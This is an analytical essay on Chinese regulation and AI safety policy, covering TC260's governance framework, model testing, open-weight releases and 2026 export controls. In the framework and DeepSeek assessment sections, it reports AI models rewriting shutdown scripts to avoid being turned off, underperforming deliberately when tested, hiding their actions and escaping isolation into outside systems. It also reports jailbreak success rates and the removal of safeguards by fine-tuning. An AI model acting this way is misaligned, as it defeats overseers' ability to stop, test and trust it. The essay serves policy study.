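China's top leaders also tend to learn of a problem only when it has become a crisis. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) describes them as generalists who depend on specialist agencies for information. Those agencies have little reason to report a problem they have avoided, and censorship mutes complaints from the public.

Once top leaders signal alarm, many agencies that have done little for years act hard and at once, each trying to prove its loyalty and claim new powers before its rivals do. Courts do little to restrain them, and companies rarely fight back. This campaign-style enforcement can be harsh enough to damage the economy, but reports of the damage have to rise through the same hierarchy, so the retreat also comes late and abruptly. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, when strict lockdowns gave way almost overnight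 to no restrictions.

Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, whom Zhang cites, give more weight to politics. They argue that inequality and gaps in regulation had existed for years, and that the approaching 2022 party congress better explains the campaign's timing. Zhang accepts that the campaign had political elements but thinks regulators had real grounds for concern in each case. The two explanations are compatible, and under either, the timing of a crackdown depends on what the leaders notice and want, which may have little to do with when a danger arises.

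### The cost and the retreat

According to *High Wire*, China's large technology companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value by March 2022 from their peak in early 2021. Project Syndicate's interview in The Strategist puts the cost at more than $1 trillion. The larger figure covers the whole fall from the peak, so it includes losses that investors would have suffered even without the campaign as China's economy slowed.

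The government clearly signalled easing in early 2022, about 18 months after the campaign began. China Policy's *Didi fined C¥8 bn for data security breaches* reports that the slowdown was pushing Beijing towards more predictable regulation, and that many experts took the Didi fine that July as a sign that the data crackdown was nearly over. Regulators became wary of frightening investors again. In December 2023 a draft rule on video games caused a sell-off the gaming regulator had not expected, and Zhang told The Wire China that agencies now had to be extremely cautious.

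Beijing still punishes large technology companies, though with more preparation. In July 2026 the market regulator ordered the travel company Trip.com to pay 5.2 billion yuan for forcing hotels into exclusive deals and lowest-price promises. Investigators analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data and consulted technical experts, according to Slaughter and May. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) presented the case as part of "regular antitrust oversight". Investors reacted much as they had in 2020. News of the investigation in January cut Trip.com's market value by more than HK$60 billion (about $7.7 billion), ChinaTravelNews reported. That loss was roughly ten times the eventual penalty.

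### Would the same powers work on a dangerous AI model?

The Chinese government could use the same power to stop an AI company. A Chinese AI developer needs app stores, investors and a filing number, and the government can cut off all of them. Officials would not have to wait for conclusive evidence, since Didi's apps disappeared from the stores long before the CAC published its findings. In 2020–2022 the authorities were worried about market power, financial risk, personal data and political control, but that difference in motive would matter little in an emergency. The national security rules applied to Didi's taxi app are probably broad enough to cover a model that helps people make biological weapons.

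The years of inaction are a more serious limit. Didi's violations went on for seven years before the state fined it, and the state could still make the company change. Zhang told Hendrix that she expected Chinese AI regulation to stay very lax "until something really bad happened". A sudden crackdown might still come in time if the first bad event were a minor accident, but if it were a catastrophe such as a pandemic, punishing the company afterwards could not undo the harm.

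Technical knowledge would matter too. The CAC needed some to work out what data Didi's apps collected, but officials in the campaign knew where to look. Merchants could see that Alibaba was restricting them, and the Trip.com case began with complaints from hotels. Outsiders may have nothing to complain about before an AI model is released, and even its developer may not know what it can do until someone tests it. In a review of *High Wire*, Yeo doubts Zhang's claim that the CAC lacks capacity, given its political power and closeness to the party leadership. Both could be right, because an agency may have the power to shut down any AI company but lack the technical knowledge to decide which one to shut down.

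Companies were also less obedient than the campaign's reputation suggests. Ant rushed to list its shares while the central bank was tightening the rules, and Didi listed in New York against regulators' advice. Both tried to get round informal pressure before complying with formal orders. An informal warning might therefore fail to stop an AI company that expects its next model to give it a lead, at least until regulators issue a formal order.

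The tutoring ban also suggests that the government has more trouble stopping activities that are easy to hide. A teacher can give lessons in a family's living room, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is much harder to hide. Beijing could probably enforce a halt to training better than it enforced the ban on tutoring. Open-weight models are more like private tutoring, since people can run them out of officials' sight.

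It is harder to judge whether the government would keep up the pressure. Restricting a leading AI company could reduce investment in China and weaken its position in its competition with the United States, and a similar fear of economic damage ended the earlier campaign. But the government kept the tutoring ban when it eased up on technology companies, and Caixin Global (2026) describes the policy as still reshaping family spending on education five years later. China's leaders can evidently restrain an industry for years, despite the economic damage, when they care enough about the goal. Halting a single dangerous model for a few weeks would be much easier for them, provided that someone told them about the danger in time.

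## How catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the easiest place to follow China's official thinking about AI catastrophes. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, but some of the people who write it work for the regulator or for the companies it regulates. TC260 drew up version 3.0 under the CAC's direction, with help from the agency's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0.

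### Loss of control

In Version 1.0, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An appendix recommended that people keep the final say at critical stages. TC260 also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

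TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes real cases drawn from industry reports. In these reports, some models refused an order to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Some noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

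TC260 concluded that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt these systems and whether safety tests work. This is a problem for the CAC, because its filing procedure depends on a model answering test questions the way it would answer the public. The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. TC260 sees signs that this has begun, and wants people to watch whether the technology will advance beyond their ability to predict and control it.

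### Weapons and open-weight models

The framework has covered weapons of mass destruction since its first version, but version 2.0 explained the danger more fully, warning of "loss of control over knowledge" about missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

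TC260 worried in particular that terrorists could get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. One remedy it proposed was to leave sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. That would limit what a model memorises but do little about documents it can look up later. Version 3.0 calls more broadly for research into common rules for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks".

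Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 wrote that these models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and that a flaw in one model can spread to everything people build on it. The only remedy it proposed was to assess such flaws more thoroughly. Version 3.0 explains more precisely that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy. TC260 criticises closed models too, because outsiders struggle to audit their safety rules.

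### What the framework asks of companies

In version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, explains that the level depends on what people use a system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. For example, a customer-service bot in one shop would rank low, while a highly capable agent running power stations across the country would rank near the top.

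Under version 3.0, companies should build safety into the design, development, launch, operation and retirement of their products. It also has a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine some of them. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

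Companies have some reason to follow the guidance anyway. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies. A poor assessment could hurt a developer that needs a filing number from the CAC.

TC260 doesn't want safety to slow the industry much, though. Version 3.0 calls innovation and development the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls as a risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A Chinese official could therefore cite the framework in support of building AI faster.

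### What China's leaders have said

Senior leaders raised the subject several times before 2026. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science and technology, told the World Economic Forum that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a probable danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes that allow a driver to accelerate, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework as soon as possible. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and similar statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. MIRI is a Californian research institute that argues AI could cause human extinction.

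Xi Jinping went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he said AI must stay "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also encouraged open source and objected to countries overstretching the idea of national security.

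Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically from AI. But in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the speech, she doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group puts more weight on the speech, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing. She thinks they paid safety little attention while Chinese models were far behind. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of capabilities before release.

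Several official warnings followed in September. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. Three days later, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his article warning about political rumours and American hacking models. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also worried about foreign spies using AI to gather data and Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign products. None of these four dangers involves losing control of an AI system.

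Chen's proposals could still help with catastrophic risk. He called for a national platform to monitor AI and give early warning, stricter security reviews, and faster legislation that would cover research and development. A platform built to catch foreign hackers could also detect a Chinese AI agent copying itself between servers, if the platform's operators knew what to look for.

The September statements came shortly before talks with the United States, so China may have meant them partly for foreign readers. The framework has had a diplomatic purpose since version 1.0, whose introduction presents it as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024). But Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at China's own cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN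 General Assembly, and earlier guidance had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 also launched version 3.0 at cybersecurity week.

### Who could test the models

Someone would have to turn these warnings into tests, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) mostly represents China abroad and advises the government. CnAISDA, which uses Tsinghua University's phone number and address, was launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its founders described it as China's version of an AI safety institute.

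The association is important because of its people, who include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced Xi, but they suspect the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

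Some of its member institutions do test models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In CAICT's 2025 tests of code-writing models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), users without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced techniques to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time, according to AI Safety in China.

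These are useful measurements of a dangerous capability, but CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, so outsiders can't tell which models did badly on which tests. Companies register for its 2026 round and receive certificates at the end. A company that expects an embarrassing result could presumably stay away.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has worked on a wider range of catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that companies can adopt voluntarily. The framework sets two kinds of threshold for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for more protection and oversight, while crossing a "red line" can mean restricting further development or release. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain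 and spread. Zhang and colleagues explain that the framework names specific tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to check for this.

Researchers at the laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tests. None of the seven models they tried in 2025 got past real defences such as a web application firewall, and they concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant hacking threat in practice. But by July 2026, on a different test, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a whole corporate network. That August, Concordia AI's monitoring platform recorded a severalfold rise in its risk indices, with multiple models crossing a key threshold.

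The industry ministry (MIIT) is planning its own benchmark. Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that an institute under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, covering 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's filing standard also has 31 risks in five groups, so the ministry has probably reused that list, which omits weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. If so, companies will have a second official test to pass, and regulators will learn little from it about catastrophic risk.

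### Adding AI to the emergency system

China already has a system for preparing for disasters, and Zhang and colleagues propose using it for AI. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, which officials have applied to earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan added AI security risks to the dangers that need to be monitored and prevented. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. But according to AI Safety in China, the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks.

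Zhang and colleagues would fill that gap with frontier safety policies, which several Western AI companies already have. In such a policy a company says in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and what it will do then. For a model that might help people make biological weapons, the four phases could work like this:

| Phase | What the developer would do |
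|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set a threshold for biological capabilities and commit to the safeguards that crossing it will require |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test regularly how much the model helps people compared with other tools, and watch for suspicious requests |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend access, including access inside the company, and report to the authorities |
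| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate what went wrong without seeking to punish anyone, revise the policy and rehearse similar emergencies |

To guard against loss of control, data centres would also watch for AI systems copying themselves and could cut off their hardware. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make both the tests and the policies compulsory. They point out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which suggests that voluntary commitments may not last.

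The proposal would be fairly easy for China to adopt. The CAC already sets numerical pass marks for chatbots, and local officials are used to emergency plans. The proposal would also cover models before their public launch, when the filing procedure is weakest. But companies that write their own thresholds may set them too high, and regulators would need experts to notice. Open-weight models are harder to control because a company can't suspend access to files that thousands of people have downloaded, so nearly all the protection would have to come from testing before release.

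The government would also need clear authority to stop a company that refused to act. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. He wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse.

A minor scare in early 2026 showed that regulators can respond quickly. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. It helped that OpenClaw was already public and its failures were easy to understand.

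### What "AI safety" means in China

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". An official who promotes AI *anquan* may want to stop a pandemic, protect a database or keep criticism of the Communist Party out of a chatbot's answers. Foreign readers who always translate it as "safety" can easily overestimate how much Chinese officials worry about catastrophe.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, and some Western researchers took this as a sign of agreement about catastrophic risk. But Alex Colville of the China Media Project found that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to the national standard for filing, which puts violations of "socialist core values" at the top of its list of risks. A set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national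 unity". When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two only assured him that the government protects every ethnic group's culture.

His evidence is strong for the binding rules, which do put political content first. It is weaker for the governance framework, which covers dangers that clearly have nothing to do with censorship, such as a model disabling its own shutdown script or terrorists learning to make biological weapons. Chinese officials seem to use *anquan* for both kinds of danger, but so far they have mainly made companies act on political content.

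CAICT's November 2025 report is another reason for doubt. In it, CAICT ranked risks by how severe they are, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries as medium priority. It rated loss of control of human-level AI as medium to low, because it considered this extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. The report contained nothing on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even though CAICT's president had previously stressed the importance of these risks.

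Ranking risks this way can mislead when the possible harm is enormous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, far more than most data leaks could cause. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Its likelihood estimate predates version 3.0, in which TC260 described models already evading shutdown and deceiving their testers. CAICT's next ranking would be a good sign of whether officials have changed their minds.

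Sheehan and Singer reply to the sceptics that guidance in China often comes before binding rules, and that China is likely to move from one to the other much faster than the United States. TC260 published a draft plan for AI standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and binding rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year of that version. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents list "operational loss of control" as a danger and state that developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour.

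The labelling rules show how fast China can move, but they also served the government's long-standing interest in controlling information. The record on dangerous capabilities is less encouraging, since TC260 dropped self-replication and biological weapons when it turned its 2024 guidance into the filing standard. The CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its 2023 rules on generative AI, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed, and has used the yearly framework to maintain its influence. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if the CAC's filing procedure required even one test of whether a model would help with biological weapons.

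### Where China stands on the ladder of attention

China has clearly reached the second of the five levels of official attention, guidance. The experts addressed catastrophic risk before Xi, whose public warning about losing control of AI came almost two years after version 1.0. China has partly reached the third level, testing and funding. State-linked institutions have measured models' hacking capabilities in some detail, and some have checked whether models give advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge.

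China has not reached the fourth level, because no binding national rule requires a developer to test for catastrophic risks or to act on the results. Only three of 13 Chinese developers had voluntarily published the results of risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not released the findings. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues checked. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led one of the draft AI laws, told an interviewer that China's oversight of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and their "timely reporting to the government".

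## China's open-weight models and its 2026 export controls

A Chinese company needs a filing number before it can offer a chatbot to the public. But the filing rules cover services, and downloadable model weights aren't obviously a service. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, including Kimi K3, so a government that wanted to hold back a dangerous model would have to act before the upload.

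### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, close an abuser's account and fix a fault for everyone at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company gives up all of these abilities when it publishes the model's weights. Suppose Z.ai discovered a month after a release that its model gave good instructions for making a nerve agent. It could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it, and a terrorist group would keep the old one.

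Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection. Tse and colleagues, who work for Concordia AI and Z.ai, cite research in which a little extra training on harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Attackers can get the model to write these examples itself.

The best open models are too big for most home computers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Their size limits direct misuse to people with money and skill, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else.

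Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the worst that a well-funded group could make it do, and to set stricter limits for it than for a closed model. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, but should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and hold back a red one. If a model turns out to be red after publication, all anyone can do is strengthen the defences of its likely targets.

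### Why Beijing has encouraged openness

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. American chip controls make such shortages hard to fix. Once the weights are public, companies with more chips can run the model themselves.

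Their openness has also made Chinese models popular with developers. They accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security, and developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. Downloads show which models programmers abroad are trying, but not whether they use them in products.

This popularity gives the Chinese government influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes cheap, capable open models as supporting China's AI diplomacy and its bid to set international rules. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that openness widens the market for Chinese AI chips and spreads Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Openness also makes China less dependent on American suppliers, which the US government could order to cut it off.

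Observers disagree about how far the state planned this. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. But according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), heads of Chinese labs told visitors to the July conference in Shanghai that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons.

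The two accounts can both be true. Companies may have opened their models for their own reasons, and the state may then have seen the advantage and backed them. Either way, a ban on open release would hurt the companies and weaken Beijing's diplomacy.

Analysts at Trivium China think the government is trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity and its own ability to control the technology. Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press in August, thought it had not yet decided how to balance them.

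### What Concordia AI's monitoring found

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the best public record of how risky these models have become. It tests models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The Risk Index for each area accounts for both a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, so a very capable model can score low if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

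*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* gives a 2025 baseline for models released over the previous year. The highest risk index recorded for any model rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for hacking and 17 per cent for chemistry. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. The hacking indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell.

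The 2026 results are more worrying. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from the second version of the platform, launched on 19 July, so the August figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier percentages.

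Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces from the GLM-5.3 documentation, suggest that much of the rise is real, at least for hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 came only about two months later and scored 54.4.

Concordia AI has no official powers, so crossing one of its thresholds creates no legal duty, and the developer decides how to respond.

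### GLM-5.3: a delayed release

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. It said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through its own servers and published the weights on 28 August.

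Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 for what it described as two extra weeks of safety evaluation. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release. The licence also requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This condition may restrain a large cloud company, but it does not stop hackers from using the model without regard to the licence.

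Two weeks is a short time, and the released model was still very capable. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both at exploiting flaws. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these run on Z.ai's servers, so the only safeguard that comes with the downloaded weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

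No official order to delay GLM-5.3 is on record. Z.ai may have wanted to look responsible, since the commerce ministry had already called it in to discuss limits on foreign access to advanced models. But the company said it delayed the model because it had turned out to be too good at hacking, and that reason is enough to explain the delay.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less training in hacking

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks, while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

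Filtering the training data should protect a model for longer than training it to refuse, because an attacker can't restore a skill the model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable protections available for open models. They contrast it with making a finished model "unlearn" something, which researchers have reversed with as few as ten unrelated training examples. A filtered model can still look things up, though, and a strong programmer, human or AI, can probably work out a good deal alone.

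Moonshot's promise is also narrower than it sounds. The company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The best closed American models set that frontier, so as they improve, Moonshot can release more dangerous weights without breaking its promise.

There is no documented government demand for this, and reports of the summer's talks name other companies. The timing is suspicious because the government had proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that generate malware eight days earlier. But Moonshot must have filtered the data before or during training, which it could hardly have done in a week, though it might have heard about the proposal in advance.

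### DeepSeek: an outside assessment

In July 2026, DeepSeek was among four companies that didn't answer a safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. Four months later, it allowed much closer scrutiny in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for but could not edit or veto.

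The model was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and may reduce the knowledge a user needs for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

The most useful results compare the model with and without guardrails, the extra filters that surround it when DeepSeek or another careful company runs it:

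| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrote a script to avoid being shut down, without guardrails | 40% of relevant cases |
| The same test, with guardrails | 12% |
| Loss of safety score when attackers tried to bypass safeguards | about 40 to 65 points out of 100 |
| Protection against such attacks that guardrails added | 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the area |

People who download the weights get the version without guardrails, which resisted shutdown over three times as often. The shutdown figures need some caution, because the model often seemed to notice that it was in a test. Even so, they look like some evidence that open release makes the risk of loss of control worse. In the same month, Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they saw no substantial evidence for including it.

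A larger gap in the assessment is that Concordia AI tested the model only by sending it requests, as a customer would. Tse and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the DeepSeek study, say that testing a model for open-weight release must include retraining it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it becomes. The results also came out in late November, more than three months after the August date in the model's name, which was too late to inform a decision about publishing it.

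Nothing on record shows that a Chinese agency asked for the study. DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind, since "systemic risk" is a term from EU law and Concordia AI took part in an EU workshop on outside evaluators. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as complying with rules. If so, these three voluntary steps are a real change, but the labs can't be relied on to take a fourth when a rival is about to release a better model.

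### Talks about closing the best models

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that since June 2026 Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The commerce ministry led the talks, with the National Development and Reform Commission taking part. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options went as far as barring public release. Reuters revealed the talks nine days before Xi told the Shanghai conference to encourage open source.

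China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* reports that officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Both ideas are meant to keep valuable technology in China and would do little to stop a Chinese user from misusing a model.

Lab leaders in Shanghai reported no pressure to close their weights, possibly because they didn't know about the talks. Graylin offers two other explanations, that the government was divided or that it had something narrower in mind than a general ban. The draft that followed in October suggests the last explanation is right.

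### The October draft

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit companies from exporting 14 of the technologies and require them to get permission to export the other 26.

The AI technologies that the draft would ban from export include large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, agents built for national defence or core government work, and certain AI chip designs, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities.

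For large models in general, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists tests that include:

- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments, which the draft doesn't name.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would easily pass the second test. The next question is whether the technology moves from China to another country. The ministries don't count selling access as a transfer, since the model can stay on a server in China while the customer abroad receives only its answers.

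| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the proposed controls |
| Runs the model abroad on its own cloud | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Moves restricted large-model technology abroad | Inside the proposed controls |
| Has already published the technology as open source or in academic papers | Outside the proposed controls |
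| Sells the technology abroad, licenses it for overseas use or lets a foreign owner take control | Advance registration for covered transfers, already in force |

Only the registration rule in the last row took effect immediately, on 16 October. It applies while the ministries revise the catalogue and covers deals already under way. Public comments on the rest closed on 15 November.

Graylin reports that Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on advanced American chips, which they use through partners abroad. According to EconoTimes, citing Reuters, researchers at major labs have asked whether the draft rules cover training or running a model on foreign-owned servers. If they do, a developer might need Beijing's permission to build its model as well as to export it.

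### Why open release largely survives

Exempting published technology is sensible because a licence would come too late. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints.

The wording doesn't make clear how the rules apply to models that haven't been published yet. On a strict reading, a developer that uploads a new 3-trillion-parameter model to an American website is moving restricted technology abroad and would need a licence first. On a looser reading, the upload itself makes the technology public, which exempts it from the rules.

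Concordia AI headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight", but CNAS saw a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. A week after the draft controls appeared, Moonshot announced that it would publish a model well above the parameter threshold within a fortnight. This supports Concordia AI's looser reading, or at least suggests that Moonshot was not worried about the stricter one.

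Jamestown's analysts expect a compromise, "tiered governance", to balance the benefits of open models against their security risks. That could mean leaving smaller models unrestricted while requiring checks on the most capable.

### Meta and Manus

Beijing has already blocked the sale of an AI company. In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026. In April the NDRC, which handles security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

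According to Graylin, by July Tencent was reportedly acquiring Manus for more than Meta's competing offer. If the deal goes through, one of China's largest companies will get the technology, and Manus's owners won't have lost money as a result.

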